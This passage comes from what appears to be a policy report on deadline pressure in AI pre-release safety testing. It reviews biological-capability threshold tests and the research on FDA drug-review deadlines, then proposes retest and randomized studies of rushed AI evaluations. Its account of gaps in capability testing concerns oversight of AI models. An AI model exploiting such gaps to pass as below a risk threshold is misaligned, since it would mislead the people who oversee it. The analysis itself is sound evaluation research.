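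Companies still use quick tests to conclude that a model is below the higher thresholds. Anthropic ruled out the need for anything beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4, and OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 after three tests of biological design. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it ran only two of the three tests. The updated models scored below the cutoff on both, and OpenAI was deciding by majority, so the third result could not have changed the decision.

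That shortcut followed OpenAI's rule, but the skipped test was the one on which the July version of Sol had come closest to the mark. Sol had scored 0.529 on it, against a mark of 0.600, and had reached a quarter of the mark or less on the other two tests. Under a majority rule, a model could do extremely well at one kind of biological design and still not count as Critical.

### What an old model can still show

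A trial of last year's models can help a developer interpret this year's test scores. If novices gain little in the laboratory from a model that outscores most virologists on a written test, a similar score for a new model is less alarming than it looks. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, both well above the actual rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

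The METR note proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on each model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. A trial could also run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out.

One trial cannot fully convert scores into practical help, though, because it gives only a rough estimate of how much models at one level help. A developer needs results at several levels to know what a higher score adds. Participants could also switch between three companies' models, so the trial doesn't show how much any one of them helped. The conversion is also useful only if scores on the quick test keep rising as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the virology questions, so if Astra is more helpful to a novice in the laboratory, this test would not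 show it.

A company that waits up to six months for the next trial also assumes that it can reverse a release. If the trial shows that a model helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

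## Drug-review deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug regulators keep public records of approvals that turn out to be mistaken, but no public register exists for wrong safety verdicts on AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for its drug reviews since the 1990s, and if a drug it approved proves dangerous, the agency issues a warning or the drug leaves the market. Researchers can therefore check whether drugs approved close to a deadline turn out worse than others. Several have done so and reached conflicting conclusions.

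### The review clock

Before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, and the agency accepted target times in return. The target is six months from application for a "priority" drug, which offers a significant improvement or treats a condition with no satisfactory alternative. For other drugs, the target was originally twelve months and has been ten since 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

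The agency has to meet the target for nine applications in ten. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) why this pushes decisions towards the last few weeks. Missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug is late, it no longer counts towards the goal, so the agency has less reason to hurry. A missed deadline is also obvious at once, unlike a bad approval, which may take years to come to light.

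### The 2008 study and its correction

The dispute began with *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. A drug counted as having a severe problem if it was withdrawn from the market or received a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label.

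The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. If he is right, the drugs in the comparison group are the exceptions.

In July 2008, Carpenter published corrected figures, a 151-page memo and the raw data. He admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, severe problems affected 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of the 226 others. Only 28% of the drugs counted as near-deadline, so Carpenter and Throckmorton must have used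 different definitions or data.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. On these counts, the near-deadline drugs had about three times the risk (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 6.5), compared with almost five times under the original percentages. The whole sample has only about two dozen problem drugs, so four or five missing warnings change the estimate a great deal.

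In 2012, Carpenter and three new co-authors revisited the question using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They defined "near-deadline" as approval within the last two months of the review clock. Their model adjusted for the disease each drug treats, the drug's priority status and novelty, the company's experience and the year of submission. The intervals below are based on the published standard errors.

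| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The withdrawal estimate is the most dramatic and the least precise. Discontinued dosage forms are a weak measure of safety anyway, because companies also drop tablets or doses that don't sell.

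FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two co-authors, Schick and Lanthier, rejected these results as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship.

### What bunching reveals

A cluster of approvals just before the legal deadline shows that the deadline affects when reviewers decide. If they approved each drug as soon as the evidence was good enough, there would be no reason for approvals to cluster around that date.

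Carpenter and colleagues used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of the review, the chance that a drug still waiting would win approval. For priority drugs, that chance peaked sharply in the sixth month. The published ratios for the periods before and after the law are reciprocals of each other, so they seem to compare the same month in the two periods. If so, approval in the sixth month became about 17 times as likely once the deadline existed, with an interval of about 8 to 39.

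The evidence from standard drugs is more persuasive because their deadline changed. Under the twelve-month target, approvals peaked in month twelve. After Congress shortened the target to ten months, the peak moved to month ten. Drugs did not become two months quicker to assess in 1997, so the deadline is by far the best explanation for the timing.

Bunching near the deadline doesn't prove that the decisions were worse. Reviewers may finish early and sign off when the decision is due. Or easy applications may go through quickly while difficult ones take all the time available, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The second explanation is weaker because the comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably often difficult too. But the delay may have led to extra data or a more careful label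 for those drugs, so the comparison can't establish whether rushing caused the problems.

The harm from rushed reviews may lie in the drugs' labels. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time for debate at the end of a review, when the agency finalises the label. According to the 2012 paper, drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. When a drug later receives a black-box warning, the FDA may therefore have been right to approve it but left out a warning it could have given from the start.

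### Two studies from 2017

Two further studies, both published in 2017, covered much the same period and reached opposite conclusions. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings...*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), again with Nardinelli as a co-author, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 of the drugs had received new boxed warnings and 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons. The timing of the review was not associated with either outcome, but priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning.

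The other study, in the medical journal *JAMA*, followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that treatments approved near a deadline had a significantly higher rate of safety events. The researchers counted 59 FDA safety communications as well as 61 boxed warnings and three withdrawals. This broader outcome gave them more events to analyze, which may be one reason they found a difference.

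Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out a large effect. If 28% of the drugs in the FDA study were approved near the deadline, as in the corrected 2008 data, and such approval tripled the risk of withdrawal, a simple test on eleven withdrawals would detect the effect only about 37% of the time. With 30 boxed warnings, the test would detect a tripling about 80% of the time, so the FDA result is reasonable evidence against an effect that large on warnings. It is much weaker evidence against an increase of a third or a half.

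The finding that approvals bunch before deadlines has held up through the dispute, and Throckmorton's description of FDA practice supports it. The higher rate of safety problems is less certain. It remained after Carpenter's correction and reappeared in the *JAMA* study, but FDA economists twice failed to find it, and its size depends heavily on which drugs and events researchers count. None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so they can't show that hurry caused the problems.

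### The December test

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty by studying informal deadlines. It found that approvals surge in December, which accounts for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in a sample from the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, when an even spread would give about 8%. There are smaller surges at the end of each month. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither rise appears in the other region. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators want to finish pending work before these dates.

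A drug can be approved in December after a short or long review, so December approvals are a better test for rushed decisions than approvals near the review deadline. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December had spent unusually long under review, and these drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also did not seem to be aiming for a lenient December decision. Drugs due for a decision in December, based on their submission dates, had no more reported side effects than the rest.

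Drugs approved in December had about 20% more side-effect reports than drugs approved in other months. The estimate is 23% for the US (interval 0% to 51%) and 18% for the EU (interval 6% to 32%). Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure because popular drugs attract more of them, but adjusting for market size in the US did not remove the difference.

The authors also estimate that the rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year. They start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports per drug. A 20% increase adds some 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of US reports involve a death. This estimate is much weaker than the finding it rests on, because a report records a suspicion and doesn't establish that the drug killed anyone. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

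### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that an approval system for the most advanced AI models should be seriously considered, under which a regulator would have to clear a model much as the FDA clears a drug. Such a regulator would probably also face pressure to meet deadlines. The FDA's experience suggests that its decisions would then cluster at the deadline, and that any harm from rushing would be harder to see than the harm from delay.

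The size of the effect at the FDA doesn't transfer to AI testing. Human trials of a drug typically take five to ten years, and the application can run to 100,000 pages. A rushed FDA reviewer still has that evidence but reads it less carefully. AI testers have to produce most of their evidence during the testing window, so a shorter window leaves them with less to judge. This is a reason to expect deadlines to do more harm in AI testing, though no one has measured it.

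The penalties for missing a deadline also differ. Congress tied money to the FDA's targets, whereas Anthropic set its own three-month interval and could change it. A launch date is more like the FDA's targets because the developer loses revenue if testing runs over, though the developer can still move the date.

The largest difference between drug reviews and AI tests is in how missed problems are found after release. Doctors, patients and companies report drugs' side effects, and the FDA records its own warnings. Even then, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster route later had some safety action, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years. Most AI models have several successors by then. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to report it, and investigators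 may never learn which model helped. A missed capability that nobody uses for harm may never be discovered.

AI researchers have the advantage of being able to test the same model again. A regulator can't repeat an approval under identical conditions with more time, but a developer that has kept a copy of the released model can give it to a new team to test a year later.

### What an AI study would need

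An AI version of the drug studies would start with a record of every pre-release evaluation. Each record would list the date testers received the model, the planned and actual end dates, the launch date, and any changes to these dates. It would also list the hours worked, the version tested, the experiments planned and dropped, and the verdict. The data should include models that developers delayed or never released. The 2012 drug analysis covered only approved drugs, so it could reveal hurried approvals but not hurried rejections.

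Bunching would be harder to interpret in AI tests than at the FDA, because a pre-release test has to end by the release. But if a developer delays a launch for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of computing capacity, researchers could see whether testers use the extra days to run experiments they had dropped, or change their verdict. This would be like watching the FDA's peak move from month twelve to month ten.

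Researchers would have to measure the outcome by retesting. Some months after each release, a separate team would test the same version of the model with larger budgets and better tools, without knowing how long the first team had. The researchers would then count how often the retest overturned a rule-out claim. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which approvals from the December rush are reviewed again in January.

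If retests overturned 15% of hurried verdicts and 5% of unhurried ones, as in the corrected drug figures, such a study would need about 140 verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The published AI testing windows number in the dozens at most, and several verdicts on the same model aren't fully independent.

A faster approach would be an experiment in which researchers recruit teams that have never worked with a particular model and randomly give some of them five business days to test it and others twenty. The researchers would then measure how many of the tasks that a much longer test had shown the model could do were missed by each team, as a share of the total. Fewer teams would be enough because each would get a score, instead of a yes or no for an event that rarely happens. Random assignment would also avoid the problem that difficult cases take longer.

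The researchers would have to decide whether the twenty-day teams could work four times as many hours or only spread the same hours over more days, because the two designs would measure different things. Since the model would already be on sale, the experiment would measure the effect of having less time, but not the pressure of knowing that a company is waiting for the results to launch it.
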